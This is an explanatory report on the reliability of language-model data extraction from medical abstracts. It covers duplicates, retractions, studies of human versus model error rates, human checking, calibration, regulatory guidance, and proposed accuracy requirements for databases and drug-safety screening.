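If the same patient appears in a surgeon's case report, a geneticist's paper and a later follow-up, a system can extract the data from all three abstracts correctly and still count three patients.

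Suppose doctors have described four patients with a disease, and one of them (25%) had seizures. If that patient appears in two reports and the database counts them separately, the share becomes 2 in 5, or 40%. If a patient without seizures appears twice instead, it falls to 20%. Duplicates also create false confirmation, because two abstracts about the same person look like independent evidence.

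Removing identical abstracts can still leave some patients overrepresented. Reichenpfader and colleagues removed 11 such abstracts but warn that this may have happened in their data, because they did not link reports to individual patients. Software can also miss a repeated article. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* describes an article that journals published twice, so it had two PubMed identifiers. Software could not have detected the duplicate automatically if either identifier had been missing.

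Reichenpfader and colleagues suggest comparing patients' characteristics, authors and hospitals to find duplicate reports of the same patient. These comparisons can mislead, because a patient will be older in a follow-up report, and two patients from the same family may have similar descriptions. Abstracts also leave out details that would tell the patients apart. Flagging a possible duplicate for a curator is safer than merging the records automatically.

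A model can accurately extract every detail from a retracted report, with a supporting quotation for each, and the data will still be false if a researcher invented the patient. A journal may also retract a paper for reasons that don't affect the facts, such as missing consent, so the database should record the reason for a retraction as well as the retraction itself.

Retractions are easy to miss because a paper may be retracted years after a system processes it. Every record in the database therefore needs the paper's identifier, and the identifiers need to be checked regularly against current retraction notices. If a paper has been retracted, any totals that used it have to be recalculated and copies of the data elsewhere have to be updated.

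Language models are a poor substitute for those notices. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three open-weight models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". All three models answered yes for most of the articles. The model that built the sarcoma records, gpt-oss-120b, answered yes for more than 90% of articles in six of the journals. The models flagged so many articles that a curator couldn't use their answers to decide which papers to exclude.

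### The case for using abstracts anyway

Despite these limits, abstracts cover more of the literature than the full papers that software can freely read. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* identified 1,066 surgical trials, but only 651 (61%) had a usable, openly available full text. However, more than a quarter of the sarcoma case reports in PubMed had no abstract.

Abstracts are also cheaper to process. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract findings about what human genes do, and compared abstracts with full papers for 100 genes. They could obtain only about 46% of the full papers. Using these produced 16.2% more findings but required about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for. When another model compared the resulting gene descriptions, it rated the full-text version better 20 times,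 the abstract version better 24 times, and the two equal 33 times.

Abstracts would probably work less well for patient data than that result suggests. What a gene does is often a paper's main finding, so authors put it in the abstract, but a patient's flat feet may appear only in a table. The gain from full text might also have been larger if the researchers had been able to obtain the other 54% of the papers.

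*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found that most of the weakest models were more accurate with abstracts than with full papers, one of them by 24.8%, apparently because they handled long texts poorly. The best models usually did better with full papers, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8%. As models improve at handling long documents, the case for using abstracts will depend more on access and cost.

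Abstracts are a reasonable source for finding patients with a condition and recording the main facts about them, but a poor one for showing that a symptom or side effect was absent or estimating how often it occurs. A database can use both abstracts and full papers if it marks which values come from an abstract alone, so that curators know which to check against the full paper before anyone relies on them.

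## Whether human checking catches the errors

Researchers who test extraction systems usually recommend that a person check the output, and the rules for some uses require it. How much this helps depends on what the person looks at. Someone who goes through a list of extracted values can correct the wrong ones, but the list doesn't show which values the system missed.

### Four ways to divide the work

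| Arrangement | Findings left out | Wrong or unsupported values |
|---|---|---|
| A person extracts and the machine checks | The machine can find what the person missed, if it reads the abstract itself | The machine can catch slips such as a miscopied number, but may raise false alarms |
| The machine extracts and a person checks everything | The person finds them only by reading the abstract as well as the output | The person can catch every kind |
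| The machine extracts and a person checks flagged items | The person finds them only if the system can flag a blank | The person catches those the system flags |
| The machine extracts and a person audits a sample | The audit shows how common they are, if the auditor reads the abstracts | The audit shows how common they are, but corrects only those in the sample |

Suppose a set of abstracts contains 1,000 findings, and a system extracts them with 80% recall and 95% precision. It returns 842 findings, of which 42 are wrong. A perfect checker who looks only at those 842 will catch all 42 errors. Even if each is a misreading of a real finding and the checker corrects it, recall rises only to 84%, and 158 findings are still missing.

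This combination of high precision and low recall is common. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found this pattern in every model it tested on trial reports, though prompts tailored to the data raised recall by up to 15%.

Abstracts are easier to check than longer documents because a checker can read the whole text in a couple of minutes. Listing the findings before looking at the model's answers is the surest way to notice omissions, but it saves little time over extracting everything by hand.

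Auditing 5% of the abstracts corrects only about 5% of the errors, but it is more useful for finding repeated mistakes. If a model misreads a particular word in 1% of abstracts, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one case, which lets the team find and correct the rest.

### How often people make mistakes

People who extract data by hand also make many errors. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, write that methodological studies suggest errors in around 15% of the data items in systematic reviews, most of them minor. They link to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a 2017 review of six studies. But that review gives no overall figure of 15%, and the studies in it counted errors in different ways:

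| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Three outcomes from eight trials, compared with the researchers' own review | 8% to 42% wrong, depending on the outcome and the review |
| Two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses | At least one trial wrong in 63% of meta-analyses |
| Published reviews, checked by a statistician | Errors in half of the reviews |
| Extractions by people with different amounts of experience | About 25% of items in error: roughly 14–16% inaccurate and 10–12% missing |

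The 15% may come from the last row, but if so, it excludes missing items. The second and third rows can't be compared with the 15%, because in those rows a review with hundreds of numbers counts as faulty if one of them is wrong.

A later randomised trial, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, measured errors item by item. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had 26 pairs of people extract data from study reports, with a median of 121 items per report. Two investigators wrote the answer key, and both missing and incorrect items counted as errors. The average error rate was 17% or 18%, depending on how each pair divided the work, so 15% is a reasonable but slightly low estimate for full papers.

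In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E, Saldanha and colleagues analysed one part of the same trial. Among the outcome data, the most important data, they found far more omissions (45%) than incorrect entries (5%). Experience made little difference overall. People who had written at least three systematic reviews had an error rate of 19%, against 21% for the others.

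Error rates seem to be lower for hospital records. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* gives a pooled error rate of 6.57% for people extracting data from medical records, but only 0.29% for data that one person types in. Most of the extraction errors therefore probably come from finding and interpreting the information. Abstracts are shorter than papers or patient records, so people should overlook less, but disagreements between annotators of the BC5CDR abstracts showed that they still overlook some things.

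*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that cross-checking by a second person reduced error rates by only about a third. The study randomly assigned 100 people to extract counts of side effects from trials of either drugs or other treatments, and then to switch. People working alone made errors in 64.65% of the drug trials and 59.90% of the others. After cross-checking, the error rates were 44.88% and 39.54%.

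Human checking also misses errors in published reviews. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 reviews of side effects against their sources. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of 10,386 trials, although 83% of the reviews stated that two people had extracted the data. In one case, reviewers recorded 482 patients with heart failure instead of 68 because they had copied the number who stopped treatment. Others entered zero when the trial report did not mention the side effect, which treats an unreported side effect as absent. When Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the direction of the effect changed in 10 and statistical significance changed in 19.

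### People correcting a model's draft

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, inside six systematic reviews that were already under way, a design called a study within reviews. For 63 studies, one team extracted the data by hand. In the other workflow, a version of Claude from 2023 or 2024 drafted the extraction and a person checked it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each answer assessed 9,341 items.

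| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items in error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors is too small to mean much. With both methods, about a quarter of the errors were major, which supports the view that most human errors are minor.

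After a person had checked Claude's work, about one in ten of the available items was still missing or wrong. Precision was almost perfect, so nearly all the remaining errors were omissions. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of items, more than the sum of their error rates (20.0%), so some of the differences must have been between two acceptable answers. A team that used disagreement to flag possible errors would therefore spend part of its time reviewing items with no error.

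*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit with patient records. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each extracted data on ten patients by hand, and for ten others corrected the output of MedGemma 3, a medical model from Google, in a program that highlighted the source of each value. Accuracy was 68% by hand (142 of 207 items) and 89% with the model (185 of 207), and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes.

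Much of that gain probably came from not having to search. A typical patient had 279 notes, and Neuse and colleagues suggest that people working by hand stopped at the first plausible value or missed later mentions. Abstracts require almost no searching, so the gain there should be closer to the two percentage points in the Gartlehner study. One clinician had also written all the reference answers, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

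The program had a serious gap because the person checking could not see when MedGemma had missed a value. When Neuse and colleagues tested the model alone on 12 kinds of information, its average accuracy was 69.3%. It returned nothing for three of them, including family history of cancer, although the records contained answers. It averaged 92% on the other nine, so people who checked only the answers it gave would have thought it was doing well.

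Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, show how much can be missing from answers that look complete. In August and September 2024 they used Elicit, a research tool built on language models, to extract seven kinds of information from 20 trial reports. They compared the results with summaries that trained reviewers had written and double-checked for a nursing website:

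| Elicit's answer, compared with the reviewers' | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, with more information | 29.3% |
| Equal | 20.7% |
| Partly equal, with important information missing | 45.7% |
| Different or wrong | 4.3% |

A person checking Elicit's answers for false statements would have found few. But 19 of the 20 answers about treatment effects left out something the reviewers had included, and a checker would have noticed only by reading the paper. In the first row, Elicit also found correct details that two people had left out. Some of these differences may reflect choices about what was worth recording.

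### Where people and models fail differently

A second reader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's. *Who Fails Where?*, a 2026 study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, compared three small models with a research assistant on 49 reports, each with 185 fields. The research assistant got 98.4% of fields right, and the best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0%.

Most of the assistant's errors broke data-entry rules, and few came from misunderstanding the medicine. The model followed those rules well but had trouble with negation and with matching a doctor's words to the permitted categories. *Who Fails Where?* therefore proposes that software check dates and numbers and that people check categories and free text.

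Skipping human checks on dates and numbers is sensible, but it would not have saved much work here. Only 8 of the 185 fields were dates or numbers, so people would still have had to check about 95% of the form. The most accurate types of field may also differ between systems. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* found that text items, such as the country or the drug name, were more accurate than numbers. A team needs to measure where its own system makes errors before deciding which fields people can skip.

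Accuracy also varied between reports. On a few, gpt-oss-20b got less than 65% of the fields right, usually because the layout was unusual or the text contained many negative or conditional findings. Someone used to correcting two or three fields per report could easily miss most of the errors in one that has more than 60 errors.

Some evidence supports using a model to check human extraction. Researchers compared Claude 2, a 2023 model, with human extractions of 160 data items, according to slides published by the EPPI Centre, which develops methods for systematic reviews. They found 21 minor errors in the human data, such as confusing 1.1 with 11.1. Claude made six errors, four of them omissions. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* proposes a similar role for a newer model. Using a model as a checker suits small projects best, since a person still has to read every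 abstract.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is a more general effect, in which the first answer people see, from a machine or a colleague, shifts their own judgement towards it. A checker who sees "lupus: confirmed" next to the invented abstract about Kikuchi disease might look for lupus, find the word twice and approve the entry. Someone who had read the abstract first would probably have noticed the word "suspected".

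Trials of human extraction suggest that anchoring on a colleague's answers has a small to moderate effect. In one common method, a second person verifies the first person's answers and can be anchored by them. In another, two people extract independently and then compare answers. If anchoring were strong, independent extraction should produce far fewer errors. Saldanha and colleagues found an average error rate of 17% for both methods, though independent extraction took 142 minutes per study and verification about 90. In an older trial, described in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, verification produced about a fifth more errors than independent extraction.

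These trials don't show how people react to a model's answers, which may look more polished than a colleague's notes. Checkers' attention may also drift when a system is right 95% of the time, because they rarely find anything to correct. This may be why some of Stinard's reference answers still included relatives' diseases after a physician had corrected the answers.

Linking each value to its source may not help much either. Saldanha and colleagues also tested software that let the checker jump to the source passage for each value. The error rate was 18% with the links and 17% without. The links make the evidence quicker to find, but the checker still has to read it critically.

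In the Gartlehner and bowel-disease studies, people who checked a model's draft were at least as accurate as those who worked by hand, so automation bias did not cancel out the benefit of the draft. But average accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's errors the checkers accepted.

A team can measure how many errors a human checker catches by planting some. If it inserts 50 wrong values among the correct ones and the checker approves 10 of them, the checker has missed 20%. At that rate, if 5% of the model's real answers are wrong, about 1% will still be wrong after the check. The team should also delete some correct values to find out whether the checker notices omissions.

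### Using confidence to choose what to review

Checking only doubtful items saves the most time, if the system can identify which items are doubtful. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or repeat the question and check whether the answer changes.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 values:

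| Stated confidence | Values | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 60% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

One common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of values:

(0.8 × |0.95 − 0.90|) + (0.2 × |0.60 − 0.80|) = 0.08

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. If people review the 200 low-confidence values, they find 40 of the 120 errors. A random 200 would contain about 24 errors, so the confidence scores help, but 80 errors remain among the values nobody checks. If the model had been calibrated, the low-confidence group would have contained 80 errors and the other group 40.

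A team can use a model's confidence scores to choose which answers to review even if the scores are badly calibrated. For example, if a model's confidence is 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one, its scores are badly calibrated but still separate the two perfectly. Calibration matters when the team needs to know how many errors remain in the answers it doesn't review.

Some tests already described show how well different warnings pick out errors, although they did not measure calibration:

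- **The model declines to answer.** In Matheson and colleagues' test on hospital records, the model's refusals would have identified only about a tenth of the problems, even if it would have been wrong on every question it declined.
- **Several agents disagree.** The cells that EviSearch flagged in its tables of trial data contained about two and a half times as many errors as a random selection of the same size would.
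- **The answer changes between runs.** Reviewing every code that did not appear in all five of Groza and colleagues' GPT-4 runs would have caught 72% of the wrong codes, at the cost of rechecking 24% of the correct ones.

Disagreement and repetition therefore look more useful than asking the model to flag its uncertainty, though the three tests differed too much to rank the methods firmly. *Who Fails Where?* recommends having a person check low-confidence reports but did not test this.

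Omissions are a problem for this method too. A system that fills in a fixed schema can attach a confidence score to a blank field, but one that marks mentions in the text can't score a mention it overlooked.

### Cochrane's CESAR study

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, is running a larger test of AI tools called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is adapted from the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. All the tools share one comparison group, in which people do the work without AI. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without starting again. This is useful because a model may be out of date before an ordinary study of it is published.

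The study will take place within about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and cover three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data. For each task, the researchers will compare people working alone, people working with a tool, and the tool working alone. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and Cochrane has five more in reserve. Gerald Gartlehner leads the study, and one of the institutions where he works, RTI International, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

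The researchers will measure accuracy, time and ease of use, and will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results change. They will also trace how errors affect the results of meta-analyses and the reviewers' confidence in the evidence. Cochrane describes the study as the first that aims to measure these effects.

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a 2026 set of slides by Gartlehner, sets strict rules for dropping a data extraction tool. A tool fails if its sensitivity is below 90%, if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 98%, or if more than 3% of items have major errors. The sensitivity limits come from a survey of what people expect from AI tools.

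Those expectations are higher than what people achieve on their own. In the 2025 study by Gartlehner and colleagues, sensitivity was 89.4% for Claude with a human check (95% confidence interval 88.6% to 90.1%) and 86.5% for people alone (85.7% to 87.3%). If CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way, both results would fall short.

CESAR extracts data from full papers, so its results on title and abstract screening will be the most relevant to people working with abstracts. The study also includes so few reviews that it may reveal little about rare errors. No results seem to be available yet. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reported that the team hoped to finish in the second half of 2026 and write up the results afterwards.

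## How reliable the extraction must be

An extraction system is reliable for a particular use if it meets four conditions:

- Each kind of serious error stays below a limit that suits the use.
- The system gives the same answer when it reads the same abstract again.
- It stays within those limits after someone changes the model, the prompt or the vocabulary.
- When it fails, people can see that it has failed.

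A system with high average accuracy can still make frequent errors on one type of finding. Suppose 50 of 1,000 findings are reported as absent, and a system records 10 of those 50 as present but gets everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but it is wrong about 20% of the absent findings.

Repeatability matters because most databases grow over months or years. If answers change between runs, the contents depend on when the system processed each abstract. Two runs of a system that is 95% accurate on yes-or-no fields would disagree on 9.5% of them (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) if its errors were random, and on none if it always made the same errors. CIOMS therefore recommends measuring stability as well as accuracy. Developers can sometimes make a model repeat its answers by fixing the random numbers it uses, but CIOMS points out that this doesn't make the underlying model more stable.

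A new model can make fewer errors overall and still introduce new ones. Suppose the old model got 50 of 1,000 test findings wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The new model may have corrected 35 of the old errors and made 25 new ones. If those 25 are reversed negations, the update has made the system more dangerous. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of texts with known answers, running the model on them after every change, and focusing human checks on whatever changed. The known answers need updating too, since a new release of the HPO may contain a better code than the one in the answer key.

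Visible failures are easier to deal with than silent ones because staff know which abstracts to rerun or read. CIOMS recommends a plan for continuing the work if the whole system stops.

### Context of use

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a way to decide how strict the limits should be. It defines a model's context of use as its specific role and scope in answering a question. The risk then depends on how much the model influences the decision, compared with other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be.

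Here is how those two factors might apply to an abstract about liver failure after a new drug. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from FDA.

| What the system does | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the drug's name while an assessor reads the abstract | Low | High |
| Fills in a case record that an assessor compares with the abstract | Medium | High |
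| Discards the abstract before anyone reads it | High | High |
| Adds the abstract to a chart of publication trends | High | Low |

The same model with the same accuracy could be good enough for the chart and far too unreliable to discard abstracts.

The draft covers processing adverse-event information about drugs already on the market. It doesn't cover uses that only make internal work more efficient and don't affect patient safety, drug quality or study results. It normally wouldn't cover a rare-disease database either, but it might if a company used the data to support an application. FDA's examples include combining registries, genetic databases and other sources to understand how a disease presents.

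### What official and professional bodies recommend

CIOMS gives the most detailed advice for drug safety. Its working group, which included regulators, companies and academics, recommends setting acceptable performance levels before testing, using realistic data, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use. Testing and human oversight should both be stricter where an error could do more harm.

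CIOMS distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" helps to design the system and monitors its operation, for example by checking samples. A human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system. An organisation that wants to run a drug-safety process with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment. CIOMS suggests starting with a large share of human review and reducing it as evidence of good performance builds up.

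CIOMS gives little specific advice on literature surveillance. It lists screening papers for adverse events among many applications, and suggests asking whether people can easily spot the system's errors and whether people and software together do better than people alone. Its case study on extraction used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to fill in case records from several kinds of source document. Match scores for cases from the literature ranged from 67% to 100%, but there were too few of these cases for a proper statistical evaluation. People checked every record, and across all the documents they had to correct an average of 2.4 of 69.4 data points per case. An abstract would contain fewer data points, so the error rate per point could be quite different.

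Flemyng et al. (2025) set out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that produce or publish systematic reviews. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any use of AI to make or suggest judgements, including in data extraction. When deciding whether to use a tool, they should consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. They may also need to pilot the tool on their own material, because it may have been tested only on English-language or open-access papers.

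The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers on recommended practice, on building and evaluating tools, and on choosing and using them. RAISE assigns responsibilities to developers as well as reviewers. Flemyng and co-authors call on developers to publish how they trained and tested their tools, along with the tools' limitations and possible biases. Without this information, a reviewer can't judge whether a tool that did well in testing would also do well on abstracts about another subject.

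In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten common principles for using AI to develop and monitor medicines. They include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. The EMA describes the principles as "broad guidance" and is working on more detailed guidelines for the EU.

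The FDA draft is not binding, and the agency still marked it "Not for implementation" in June 2026. It is unclear when a final version will appear. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading agency-wide work on AI. In November, FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

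### No official pass mark

None of these bodies seems to have set a minimum accuracy. CIOMS gives no such figure in its chapters on risk, oversight and validation. FDA recommends matching the acceptance criteria to the risk of each use. According to Cochrane (2025), the AI methods group it shares with the other three organisations was still "exploring acceptable AI accuracy standards". The limits in Cochrane's CESAR study come closest to a minimum, but they only determine which tools stay in the study.

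CIOMS describes a Canadian questionnaire in which government departments answer 65 questions about the risks of an automated decision system and 41 about safeguards. The resulting percentage score places the system in one of four levels. The score measures how much harm the system could do, so it can help decide how strict a test should be, but not whether the system has passed.

Numerical limits are lacking partly because the technology changes so quickly. The CIOMS group first met in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025) shows that the group later reorganised its draft around general principles. CIOMS explains that detailed rules would soon have been out of date. A single limit would also suit few uses, because the consequences of each kind of error differ so much between them. But without any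 numbers, a company can set its own limit after seeing its results. Publishing the limit before the test would prevent this.

### If the machine makes no more errors than people

Human extraction is an obvious standard of comparison, and it suggests a simple argument for replacing people:

1. People make errors at a rate *h*.
2. The machine makes errors at a rate no higher than *h*.
3. Equal error rates do equal harm.
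4. Therefore the machine may replace people.

Step 3 often goes unstated, and it can easily be false. Suppose people get 10% of items wrong and a quarter of their errors are major. That makes 2.5 major errors per 100 items. If a machine gets only 8% wrong but half of its errors are major, it makes 4 major errors per 100 items, so it does more harm despite its lower error rate.

A model can also do more harm than several curators whose errors are just as frequent and severe, because its repeated mistakes distort totals more than their scattered ones.

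Even where step 3 holds, replacing people may not be the best use of the machine. Flemyng and co-authors cite an estimated 13% risk that a single person screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study. Suppose a machine also misses 13%. If it replaces the person, the team still misses 13%. If both screen every abstract and the team keeps whatever either one selects, the result depends on how far their errors overlap:

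| Studies the person missed that the machine also misses | Studies the team misses |
|---|---|
| All | 13% |
| Half | 6.5% |
| 13%, as expected if their errors are independent | 1.7% |

Because either the person or the AI can let a study through, there are more irrelevant studies to read. Flemyng and co-authors suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone.

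CIOMS treats matching human performance as necessary but not sufficient. If a system can't match people, or if the risk is too high, the organisation should consider adding manual steps and leaving a person in full control of the final output. A system that performs better than people in testing still needs monitoring afterwards.

### The cost of leaving abstracts unread

Supporters of automation can reply that people will never read most of the literature, so the machine should be compared with no reading at all. In the earlier example of 10,000 abstracts with 200 reportable cases, a team that had time to read only 2,000, chosen at random, would find about 40 cases even if it made no mistakes.

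System A from that example (recall 95%, precision 50%) would flag 380 abstracts containing 190 cases. The team can read those, then spend its remaining 1,620 reads on a random sample of the rest and find perhaps two more. The team would then have 192 cases instead of 40, even though half the flagged abstracts are not cases.

This argument for using a machine is strong where nobody would otherwise read the abstracts, but weaker where the machine would replace people who already read them. It also does not justify publishing unchecked output as fact, because a false entry can do more harm than a missing one. A team can still use the output and limit the harm by labelling unchecked records so that others can exclude them.

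### Requirements for three uses

No official body sets limits for the three uses in this table, so the requirements are reasoned proposals.

| Use | Error to limit | Test | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a large literature for hypotheses | Error rates that differ between the groups compared | Check a sample from each group | Read the abstracts behind a pattern and test it on new data |
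| Filling a rare-disease database | False links between diseases and features | Check entries against abstracts, and plant errors to test the curators | Approve each entry before publication |
| Detecting reportable drug reactions | Missed cases, especially serious and unexpected ones | Run the system on cases found without its help | Read every flagged abstract, and all abstracts on new drugs |

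#### Exploring a literature

A researcher looking for ideas can tolerate many scattered errors. Suppose a share *p* of patients have a symptom. The system records it in a share *s* of those who have it and, wrongly, in a share *f* of those who don't. The share of patients recorded with the symptom is then

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.05, a symptom that affects 50% of one group and 30% of another will appear to affect 47.5% and 30.5%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 17, but the researcher would still notice it.

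A comparison between groups can be misleading if their error rates differ. Suppose 30% of patients have the symptom in both groups, but the false-positive rate *f* is 0.05 in one and 0.15 in the other, perhaps because the second group's abstracts contain more lists of negative findings. The system will record the symptom in 30.5% and 37.5% of patients, a false difference of seven percentage points.

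An overall accuracy score wouldn't show this. Before pursuing a pattern, the researcher should check a random sample of abstracts from each group, including those where the system recorded no symptom. With 200 abstracts per group, about 140 patients in each would not have the symptom. That is enough to detect a difference between error rates of 5% and 15% about four times in five, but usually not a difference of one or two percentage points.

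This use doesn't require checking every record. But someone who compares hundreds of symptoms will find some differences by chance even if every extraction is correct, so a promising pattern needs to be confirmed in other patients. If the researcher publishes the pattern as a result without confirming it, the context of use has changed and the limits should be stricter.

#### Filling a rare-disease database

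In a database, false links matter more than omissions, provided that the system stores missing information as "not mentioned" and not as "absent". The acceptable rate is low because each disease has many entries. Ten patients with 20 recorded features each make 200 entries. This is how often such a disease would have at least one false entry if errors were independent:

| False entries | Diseases with at least one |
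|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 10% |

If the database's managers would accept a false entry in one disease in ten, the error rate can be at most 0.05%. To show that a system meets this limit without human help, they would need to test it on about 6,000 independent findings and see no errors. That is a large test for one version of one model, and current models would probably fail it. In the sarcoma study, about 5% of answers were wrong, although many of the errors concerned details such as durations, which would not create a false link.

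Curators therefore still have to approve the entries. If 0.5% of the system's entries are false and curators catch 90% of them, false entries making up 0.05% of the total remain. If 5% are false, curators would have to catch 99% to get the same result, which is unrealistic for people checking long lists. The managers can measure the catch rate by planting false entries.

Databases made by hand may not meet a limit of 0.05% either, so it would be unreasonable to reject a useful tool for that reason alone. But the calculation shows that curators should double-check any link that rests on a single patient, because one misreading is enough to create it. Links seen in several patients are safer, as long as the curator has confirmed that the patients are different people and that the model hasn't misread the same phrase each time.

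When the HPO changes, the managers should rerun the coding step on the stored phrases and have a curator review every code that differs. They don't need to repeat the whole extraction.

#### Detecting reportable drug reactions

Early warnings about a drug often depend on a handful of cases, so even a modest miss rate can be serious. Suppose three abstracts describe liver failure after a new drug. If the system misses 20% of cases, it has a 49% chance of missing at least one. With a miss rate of 5% the chance is 14%, and with 1% it is 3%. A miss rate of 1% is a sensible target for serious reactions that aren't yet in the drug's official product information. A higher rate is acceptable for rashes and headaches that are already known side effects.

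To support a limit of 1%, a test needs about 300 such cases with none missed. If only 2% of abstracts contain a reportable case of any kind, a team would have to read at least 15,000 abstracts to collect them, which takes 500 hours at two minutes each. CIOMS warns that a smaller test set built with a keyword search for likely cases can make recall look too high, because cases that are hard to find are less likely to get into it.

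Adding cases to a test set also inflates precision. The system in the earlier example has a precision of 50% when 2% of abstracts contain a case. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms, its precision would be 98% on a test set where half the abstracts contain a case. A team that relied on this test would expect about 2% of alerts to be false, but in actual use half would be.

A better source for measuring recall is the set of cases that people found in earlier years by reading every abstract in the search results. This set leaves out cases those people missed, so it measures only how well the system finds what people find. Precision has to be measured on a random sample of the abstracts the team normally receives.

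Checking a few rejected abstracts cannot replace this test. In the same example, 10 of the 9,620 abstracts the system rejects contain a case. A random sample of 300 rejected abstracts would probably include none of the 10. The team could then conclude only that at most about 1% of the rejected abstracts contain a case. The system could still have missed about 96 cases, which would mean a recall as low as 66%.

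People should read every flagged abstract, and a medically trained assessor should judge whether the drug could have caused the reaction. For new drugs, the team should read all the abstracts, because missing a case is much worse than reading an abstract unnecessarily. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to overlook very rare errors. Mixing in known cases from time to time would show whether the readers are still paying attention.

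If the system starts to miss serious reactions, the team shouldn't wait for a new model. CIOMS gives the example of software that wrongly classifies some serious cases as non-serious. Staff could review every case it marks as non-serious until they understand the fault. For literature screening, that would mean going back to reading the rejected abstracts, so the team needs to keep those abstracts and have enough trained people to read them.
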